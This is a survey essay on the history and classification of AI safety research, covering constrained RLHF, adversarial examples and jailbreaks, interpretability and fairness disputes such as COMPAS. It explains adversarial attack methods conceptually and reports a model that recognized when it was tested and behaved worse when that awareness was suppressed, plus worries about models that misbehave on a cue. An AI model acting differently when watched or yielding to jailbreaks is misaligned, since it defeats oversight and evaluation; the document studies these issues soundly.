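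A limit on the average has the same weakness here as it does for the delivery robot, because a model can stay within it and still give a few very harmful answers. Developers also can only estimate the average from a sample. Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues addressed this sampling problem in 2025 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then test it on separate data and accept it only if they can be confident, at a level chosen beforehand, that its true average is within the limit. The guarantee still depends on the model that measures harm, because a dangerous answer that this model fails to recognize does not count toward the limit.

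The older research also continues without language models. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent should avoid risk when it does not discount later rewards. Like Heger's work in 1994, it treats risk avoidance as a mathematical question.

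## Adversarial robustness

Safe RL researchers mostly wanted to prevent accidents, while research on adversarial robustness deals with deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The best-known cases involve image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a network labeled correctly and changed their pixels so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network then labeled a varied set of these photographs as ostriches. The researchers called such inputs "adversarial examples".

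Random noise fools classifiers much less often than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth of the size. Changes made for one network could also fool another. In one test, 43% of the altered digits fooled a second network trained on entirely different images, while random noise of the same size fooled it less than 3% of the time.

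### The mathematics

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, δ for the change, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The usual problem is to find the change that does the most damage without exceeding a size limit ε:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which researchers often measure by the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 0.02 means that no pixel can change by more than 2% of the range. For large networks, researchers usually have to settle for an approximate answer. A weak search can miss damaging changes, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

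Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used linear classifiers to explain why such small changes matter. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "not a cat". The classifier has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a picture of a cat scores 1. An adversary who can move each input by 0.02 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each move takes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 off the score, so together they take off

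1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2

The score falls from 1 to −1. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the probability of "cat" drops from 73% to 27%, which changes the classifier's answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.06.

The score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs. The total effect grows with n even though ε stays the same, and a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

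"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples along with ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly reduced errors on ordinary digits, which is the result the abstract reports. The introduction describes adversarial examples as evidence of blind spots in training algorithms. A historian who classifies papers by stated aim would therefore have trouble calling this one AI safety, because it is mainly about how neural networks learn and how to improve that learning.

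### Who discovered adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues begin their account with the "intriguing discovery" that Szegedy's team published at a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli (2017) say in *Wild Patterns* that the main misconception about the field is that it started then. They begin their history with studies of spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005.

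Many of those filters were linear classifiers that took words as input instead of pixels. Spammers disguised words that raised a message's spam score and added words common in legitimate mail. Researchers worked out that changing the words with the largest weights first would fool a filter while keeping the message readable. This is the same calculation as in the cat example, except that the attacker makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

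The two histories come closest in 2013. That year Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive attack fooled a nonlinear version only 0.025% of the time. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors thought the attack was poorly suited to nonlinear classifiers. They made a better choice of what to change by using the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to each input. Their attack defeated nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and they demonstrated it on handwritten digits as well as PDF files.

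Biggio and colleagues presented their paper on evasion attacks in September 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs on adversarial examples that December. Biggio and Roli's timeline dates papers by peer-reviewed publication, so it places the Szegedy paper in 2014 and makes the three-month gap look longer.

The choice of discoverers depends on what someone thinks they discovered:

| The discovery | Apparent discoverers | Date | What they were studying |
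|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can design an input to fool a trained classifier | Dalvi and colleagues, then Lowd and Meek | 2004–2005 | Spam filters |
| Gradients make it possible to fool nonlinear classifiers | Biggio and co-authors | September 2013 | Malware detection |
| Changes that people can barely see fool deep image classifiers | Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 | What neural networks learn |

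A history of adversarial robustness could start even before 2004, since Biggio and Roli mention an earlier experiment in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.

They also have a stake in the longer history, since it gives their 2013 paper priority over the more famous one. The publication dates still support their account, and some deep-learning researchers have since adopted a similar one. A 2025 assessment of the field, discussed below, opens with a 2004 spam example, though it credits John Graham-Cumming instead of Dalvi.

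The spam researchers belong at the start of a history of the problem because they came first, but there is no evidence that they prompted the 2013 work on images. Szegedy's team was trying to find out which features of an image mattered to a network, and expected that changing the label would require large, visible alterations. Their 13 references include nothing on spam filtering or on attacks against machine learning. Biggio and Roli accept that the two groups made the discovery independently, but complain that deep-learning researchers then spent years rediscovering known results, such as the use of a substitute model to prepare an attack on a model that the attacker cannot inspect.

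### Security, reliability or safety

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recommended adversarial examples as a topic for security research because they are "a concrete problem in AI safety", although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed security as a separate topic less than a year earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and others, gives protection against attackers as one reason to study defenses. Another is to measure the gap between machine and human abilities, since a classifier can beat humans on ordinary images but do no better than guessing on altered ones. Researchers with this second motive are doing basic machine learning research and need not be thinking about harm.

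The security label came under attack from within the subfield. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at well over fifty papers on defenses and found that nearly all assumed the same contest. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and can change it only within the limit ε. Few real attackers face either restriction:

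- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.
- The author of a malicious program can rewrite it in any way that leaves it working.
- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, because the viewers will put up with it.

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice. They found no compelling example.

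Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a defense against small changes can leave a system less secure. Many defenses cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so an attacker can keep submitting ordinary inputs until one fails. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. Protection against one kind of change also didn't extend to others. When they altered the backgrounds of handwritten digits but left the digits readable, the best defense of the time failed on every image. Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than their inventors reported.

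Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting research on small changes to inputs as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Goodfellow was a co-author, although he had helped popularize the problem of small changes. He had meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but so far that had not happened. The paper records some of his disagreements with his co-authors. He thought that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that basic research on small changes might still help security later.

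The critique is convincing about the papers it covers, but Gilmer and colleagues exempt much of the older research on spam and malware, which dealt with real attackers whose behavior had been studied. Biggio and Roli had made the related point that an attacker usually wants the model to make a confident mistake and has no reason to minimize the change. The security label therefore fits the neglected early work better than it fits the image research that made the subject famous.

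The critique gives historians of AI safety a reason to distinguish a paper's aim from its effect. A defense paper whose stated aim is to protect self-driving cars meets the Safety Conception even if no attacker would behave as assumed. But if researchers took Gilmer's advice and described the same experiments as improving "core machine learning functionality", the work would look more like capabilities research.

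The case for counting robustness research as safety work depends on what people use models for. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) note that neural networks may be used to detect intruders and malware, and that these protections fail if an attacker can deceive the detector. They accept much of the earlier criticism and ask researchers to study visible changes to inputs and attacks that designers have not foreseen. Their argument is strong when the model is itself a safeguard, but much weaker when the model sorts holiday photographs.

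Hendrycks and colleagues also address part of Critch's reason for giving robustness a low score, which was that industry would pay for it anyway. They agree that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but think these incentives are too weak to make companies prepare for rare and extreme events. They say this about accidents, though, and a company under constant attack from fraudsters may already have enough incentive.

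In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers, research on adversarial attacks forms a cluster of its own, which they describe as cybersecurity and count as part of technological safety. They were likely to find such work because "robust" was one of their three safety-related search terms, though they removed papers that gave no clear safety motivation. Adversarial attacks still ranked only sixth among the eight types of risk they counted, well behind noise and outliers, the most common.

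### Jailbreaks

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem of jailbreaks with the earlier problem with images and conclude that it is harder to define, solve and measure. The group works at Anthropic and ETH Zurich and includes Carlini, who also worked on the 2019 guide and the 2021 agenda.

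Jailbreak research no longer limits how much an attacker can change the input. Image researchers needed that limit because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the question looked like, so a jailbreak attacker can write anything. Gilmer's main objection, that researchers imposed a rule real attackers would ignore, therefore doesn't apply to jailbreaks, where the attackers exist and the rule has been dropped.

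But limiting how much an attack could change an image had also made progress measurable, because researchers could count wrong labels. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model to judge answers. Some of these models classify every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to a criminal. Attacks are also harder to search for in text, because words can't be changed gradually the way pixels can. Automated methods found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, while people still find the strongest ones on language models. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

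Some methods developed for image classifiers carried over to language models, with weaker results. Adversarial training still helps, but developers can train only against attacks they know about. Researchers could sometimes prove that no change to an image below a certain size would alter the classifier's answer, but nobody has a comparable guarantee against jailbreaks.

The most useful part of the earlier research on image classifiers may be its record of failed defenses. Image researchers learned that a defense can't be trusted until it has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Rando and colleagues see the same pattern starting again with language models. Some developers look for warning signs in a language model's internal activity, much as earlier researchers tried to detect altered images from a classifier's internal activity. Later attacks defeated those image detectors,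 and researchers have already found weaknesses in the language model versions.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that newer models are harder to attack. They grant that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to label every input correctly. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can appear in too many forms for anyone to verify that a model will never reveal it. A third is that the field only looks stuck because it has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Gilmer had asked for that shift, and slower progress may be a consequence of it.

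Their assessment, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, gives the older image research more scientific credit but does not support the claim that it protected anyone. They say robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade. But they recommend working on more problems of that kind, defined precisely enough to tell whether a method works, because researchers who can't solve the simple version have little hope of solving the harder one. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they want each paper to state whether it addresses a real threat or aims at scientific understanding.

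Jailbreaks also made "safety" a more natural label. A chatbot's refusals exist to prevent harm, so research on how they fail is safety research on almost any definition. The causal influence rule gives some support for extending the label back to the image work, since some of the same people moved from that work to jailbreaks and took their methods with them. The aim rule gives much less support, at least for the papers by Szegedy and Goodfellow.

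*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, counts adversarial robustness as safety when the target is a language model or an agent, but as reliability when it is a narrow vision model. Silva and Oduro wanted to keep general improvements in reliability from counting as safety, and they acknowledge that older agendas drew the line elsewhere. They also chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it and they wanted to criticize what it leaves out.

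Silva and Oduro's rule is easy to apply, but it ignores how much harm a failure could do. Research on altered stop signs that could cause a fatal crash counts as reliability, while research on tricking a chatbot into telling an offensive joke counts as safety. Even the same altered photograph counts as a reliability problem if it fools an image classifier and a safety problem if it fools an agent built on a language model. Silva and Oduro needed the rule only for papers published from 2020 to 2025. If a historian applied it to earlier decades, almost all of the work by Dalvi, Biggio, Szegedy and Goodfellow would fall outside AI safety, and the history of adversarial robustness as a safety problem would begin with language models.

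## Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

Histories of mechanistic interpretability leave out earlier work, partly because of its name, much as deep-learning researchers' first accounts of adversarial examples left out the work on spam filters. AI safety researchers adopted the name after 2020 for research into how a neural network computes its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that popular guides to the subject often start their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. By then, researchers had spent more than forty years building programs that explain their own conclusions, and about five years looking inside neural language models.

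### From MYCIN to DARPA

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It used several hundred if-then rules. One was that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that used it, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion.

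MYCIN's rules didn't always include the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who tried to teach medical students from these rules, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule, but its program did not include the fact that the drug discolors growing teeth. William Swartout's later system XPLAIN recorded the medical knowledge behind each step so that it could give such reasons.

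Shortliffe's group expected doctors to reject advice they could not question. Explanations would help get the program accepted and let a doctor catch a mistake before it affected the patient. Later research on explanation has the same two aims.

A neural network has no if-then rules to show its users. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called Explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021 to help analysts and operators judge when to trust a learning system. David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the results and reported that people preferred systems that explained themselves, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough. The program made "XAI" a common label. People who use it for MYCIN are applying it retroactively, though the two projects had much the same purpose.

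### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works on any classifier because it never looks inside. It alters the input many times, records how the classifier's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Write f for the classifier and g for the simple model. LIME looks for the g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

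Here z is an altered input, z′ records which parts of the original remain, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for inputs closer to the original. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complicated explanations, for instance by ruling out any that use more than ten words.

Suppose a classifier gives a message a 92% probability of being about atheism, and LIME tests two of its words, "Posting" and "Host":

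| Words left in | Classifier's probability | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "Posting" only | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| "Host" only | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The best simple model starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "Posting" is present and adds 0.3 if "Host" is. The weights on these two words are the explanation, and they reveal a fault in the model being explained, because neither word has anything to do with atheism.

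The figures above are invented, but a real classifier had the same fault. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test messages. It relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The story of the network that learned to recognize shadows instead of tanks describes the same kind of mistake.

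LIME shows what a classifier responds to near one input, but not how it arrives at the answer. It can also miss the cause, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, so it can't identify sepia tone as the cause, because the tone is a property of the whole photograph.

"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) begins by warning that people won't use a model they don't trust, and soon adds that blind faith in a medical or counterterrorism prediction could be catastrophic. A historian who classifies papers by their stated aim could therefore use the first page to file this one under either product adoption or safety.

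### The sanity checks

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which Biggio and his co-authors also used to choose what to change in an input when attacking a model. Other researchers modified the gradient to get cleaner pictures and often judged the results by eye.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on anything the network has learned. Goodfellow was again a co-author. They ran two tests:

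- Random weights: they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until nothing learned remained. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time.
- Random labels: they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images it could only guess.

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests. The weights test gave the clearest results:

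| Method | What it does | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how strongly each pixel affects the answer | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Guided Backprop | Discards negative gradients while working back to the image | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps together | The map hardly changed |
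| Integrated Gradients; gradient × input | Multiply a gradient by the input | Positive and negative values were scrambled, but the object stayed visible |

An edge detector, which does not use a neural network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues use medical scans to illustrate the danger. If an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random, it does not explain the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

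The result is strong evidence against Guided Backprop and against trusting maps just because they look sensible, but much weaker evidence against saliency maps in general, since the plain gradient passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review, counts only two methods as fully passing. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that several others also respond to random weights if researchers don't multiply by the input. Even a method that passes can produce maps that depend on the network but mislead people about it.

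### Circuits

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing a series of articles on "circuits". Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set transparency aside as a separate topic from accidents. In the new articles, he and his colleagues tried to interpret the weights of Inception v1, an image network. They traced a neuron that responds to cars back to earlier neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. A saliency map would highlight the car in the picture, whereas a circuit is meant to describe the steps the network takes to recognize it.

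Olah called this approach "mechanistic" and, unusually for the inventor of a label, has explained why. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has confirmed more than once that he wanted to distinguish it from saliency methods, which were losing credibility. They cite the sanity checks as one reason for that loss.

Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to language models. They compared their work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable code from a compiled program. One of their best-known findings was "induction heads", which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B A B A, an induction head uses the B that followed an earlier A to raise the probability that B comes next.

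The contrast with saliency made less sense for language. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016, and had their own workshop by 2018. They looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and trained "probes", small classifiers that predict properties such as a word's grammatical role from a model's internal activity. They had also faced a similar problem, when some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

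Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the circuits approach was new in computer vision but continued existing work when researchers applied it to language. Their examples, which include dates, support this well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares interpretability to psychology before neuroscience and describes the field as having mostly relied on black-box techniques. That description fits LIME, but it gives readers little idea of what NLP researchers had been doing.

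### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- Narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals.
- Narrow cultural: research by the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety.
- Broad cultural: any interpretability research, especially on language models.

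The technical meanings are versions of the method rule, and the narrow cultural one is the community rule. A paper can count as mechanistic under one rule and not under the other. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. This is a causal test, so it fits even the narrow technical meaning. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, counted activation patching as mechanistic in a popular 2022 guide. He credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models but classified that paper as non-mechanistic. Two groups had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, before the paper he credited.

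Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by how the lead authors entered the field, a method that was bound to produce two groups. But Nanda's guide independently supports the division. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace that culture to people who came from outside NLP, often because they feared that language models posed an existential risk.

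By 2024 many NLP researchers had adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to students looking for advisers and funders looking for grant recipients. The label originally distinguished the study of circuits from other methods, but some people came to use it for all interpretability research. Others never accepted the distinction. Wikipedia's *Mechanistic interpretability* describes the field as a subfield of explainable AI.

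### Casper's charge and the replies

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT and himself a member of the AI safety community, argued in 2023 that its interpretability researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" existing work. He gave several examples:

- Olah's team called a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Machine-learning researchers had studied a closely related problem as "entanglement" since 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used "polysemous" and "superposition".
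- A 2022 method for detecting dishonest answers from a model's internal activity was a kind of probe, but the paper did not discuss the earlier research on probes.
- Safety researchers worry that a model might behave well until some cue tells it that it can misbehave. Casper thought that finding this was almost the same technical task as finding a trojan, a hidden behavior that someone plants through poisoned training data.

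He also reported hearing senior people advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. In his survey of methods for studying networks' internals, only 4 of 21 subsections relied significantly on work from the safety community.

Some of the people Casper criticized replied that they had known the earlier work and thought theirs was importantly different, though they admitted forgetting to cite it. Others objected to the comparison with trojans, because what counts as deception depends on how a model reasons, and deception may not show up as a sharp change in behavior. Another reply was that separate groups often study the same idea under different names, and that Casper needed an example of someone repeating earlier experiments and presenting them as new.

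That last reply is fair, since a shared topic doesn't prove duplication. Casper acknowledged that Olah's team seemed to know the entanglement research and later discussed it much more fully, but he said he cared less about missing citations than about the confusion and redundant work that followed. His examples show that the new vocabulary made older work harder to find, but he did not measure how much effort anyone wasted.

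A more ambitious defense is that mechanistic interpretability has its own aims and standards of evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace cause and effect, and can be proved wrong. LIME does not meet this definition because it does not describe a model's internals.

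The definition is clear, but it doesn't separate the two communities. Some NLP researchers were running causal tests before 2020, while Saphra and Wiegreffe find that current mechanistic work rarely mentions causality. A historian who applied the definition consistently would have to include some of the older work and exclude much of the work now called mechanistic interpretability.

Casper, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with academics from Harvard and MIT.

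### Explanations owed to the people affected

The explanations discussed so far were for doctors, analysts or engineers. AI ethics scholars have been more concerned with the people a decision affects, such as someone whose loan application a bank has refused. They argue that the bank owes that person reasons, whether or not giving them makes the system any safer. The "T" in the name of the FAccT conference stands for transparency. On this view, much of explainable AI belongs to AI ethics.

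Someone refused a loan needs a different kind of explanation than a safety researcher does. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have changed the decision, for example that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can check, dispute or act on this explanation. Producing it doesn't require examining the model's internals, and a diagram of the model's circuits would be useless to most applicants.

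Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception fits this division because it covers only explanations meant to prevent harm. But a single explanation can both prevent harm and give someone the reasons they are owed. For example, an explanation showing that a bank's model penalizes certain neighborhoods gives an applicant grounds for complaint and lets the bank stop harming others.

AI safety researchers have also used the legal argument. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and led the 2016 agenda, wrote in 2025 that some mortgage decisions cannot legally be made with AI because the law requires an explanation and the systems are opaque. He presented this as one more reason to invest in interpretability. The argument supports wider use of AI as much as it supports the applicant's rights.

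### Reassessments in 2025 and 2026

Some safety researchers doubt that mechanistic interpretability helps much. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and, as Transformer reports, attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. If he is right, the field has spent its money badly, but its research would still count as AI safety under the aim rule, which includes failed research.

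The people doing the research have also changed course. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. They had predicted that probes built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now choose a safety problem first, then try the simplest method that might solve it.

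Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests but had become good at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness, called a steering vector. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique.

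Nanda and colleagues say that such work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter. The name does matter for classifying research, because the same team's work can now count under one rule and not another. The new projects fail the narrow technical definition, since they aim to change or predict behavior and need only a partial understanding. Yet they have a clearer safety purpose than a study of how an image network recognizes cars. They still count under the community rule, because the same people are doing both kinds of work.

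Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks to research likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning will miss more. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey thinks the need for interpretability has grown, which is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's view, but both views are reasons not to make full reverse engineering the priority.

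Some researchers still pursue the original goal. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI and is now at the startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that networks may be easier to understand than researchers thought. He reexamined a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats and cars, and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata has promised results on modern language models, but until they appear, a reinterpreted neuron in an old image network is weak evidence about models that large.

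The shift toward simpler tools has also brought mechanistic interpretability closer to the research its name once distinguished it from. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to 2013 NLP research on word meanings, and probes are older than the circuits articles. Saliency methods have returned too. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improved tool for reading the concepts a language model represents partway through its computation. One improvement uses layerwise relevance propagation, a saliency method that other researchers introduced in 2015 to show which pixels influenced an image classifier.

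## Fairness research and AI ethics

Fairness researchers, who belong to the AI ethics community, study whether decisions such as loan refusals are unfair. Some writers on AI safety exclude this work, and others include it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside as an urgent but separate problem. Four years later, the science writer Brian Christian gave it a chapter near the start of *The Alignment Problem*. Some prominent AI ethics scholars reject the idea that AI ethics and AI safety share a history.

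### The COMPAS dispute

Christian's main example of unfairness is COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, took the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked what happened to those people over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their data give these rates:

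| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disagreed about whether the program was biased, though both had their arithmetic right. ProPublica called it biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for everyone, since roughly six in ten high-scoring defendants of either race went on to reoffend.

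Later that year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Chouldechova's proof uses only counting. It considers a group of N people with base rate p, where v is the precision, m is the miss rate and f is the false-positive rate.

1. Of the pN people who reoffend, the program flags (1 − m)pN.
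2. Those people are a share v of everyone flagged, so the program flags (1 − m)pN / v people in all.
3. The remaining flagged people, (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v of them, do not reoffend.
4. Altogether (1 − p)N people do not reoffend. Dividing the third number by this one gives

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If precision and the miss rate are fixed, the false-positive rate depends only on the base rate. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 30%. In the second group the base rate is 20%. The program flags 140 of the 200 people who reoffend and 60 of the 800 who don't, or 7.5%. People who don't reoffend are four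 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the program is equally precise and misses equally often in both.

To close the gap by bringing the first group down to 7.5% at the same precision, the program would have to miss more than 82% of the people in that group who reoffend. Closing it by raising the second group to 30% at the same miss rate would cut precision for that group to 37%. A more accurate program would reduce the conflict, but only perfect prediction or equal base rates would remove it.

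The formula explains much of ProPublica's result, but not all of it, because COMPAS did not have exactly equal precision or miss rates across races. If precision had been 60% and the miss rate 40% for both races, the base rates in Broward County would still have produced false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%.

### Was it a misspecified objective?

Christian introduces the alignment problem with three examples. In the first, a language model computes "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" as "nurse". The second is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In the third, a game-playing agent that Dario Amodei trained at OpenAI drives its boat in circles to collect points and never finishes the race. Christian treats all three as failures to make a system do what people want.

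This works well when a program predicts a stand-in for what people care about. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost, and because less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, it scored them as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Cost was the wrong objective in the same way that points were for the boat. COMPAS has some of the same trouble, because the records show whom the police caught and charged, which may differ from who committed crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, the base rates in the formula are wrong too.

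But correcting the records would not settle the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe unless the corrected base rates were equal. The problem was that people with opposed interests wanted different things from the program and no specification could have satisfied all of them, not that someone wrote the objective down wrongly. One can widen "alignment" to include choosing between competing claims, as Gabriel did when he gave it a normative part. Fairness research then counts as alignment research, though "misspecified" no longer describes the problem well.

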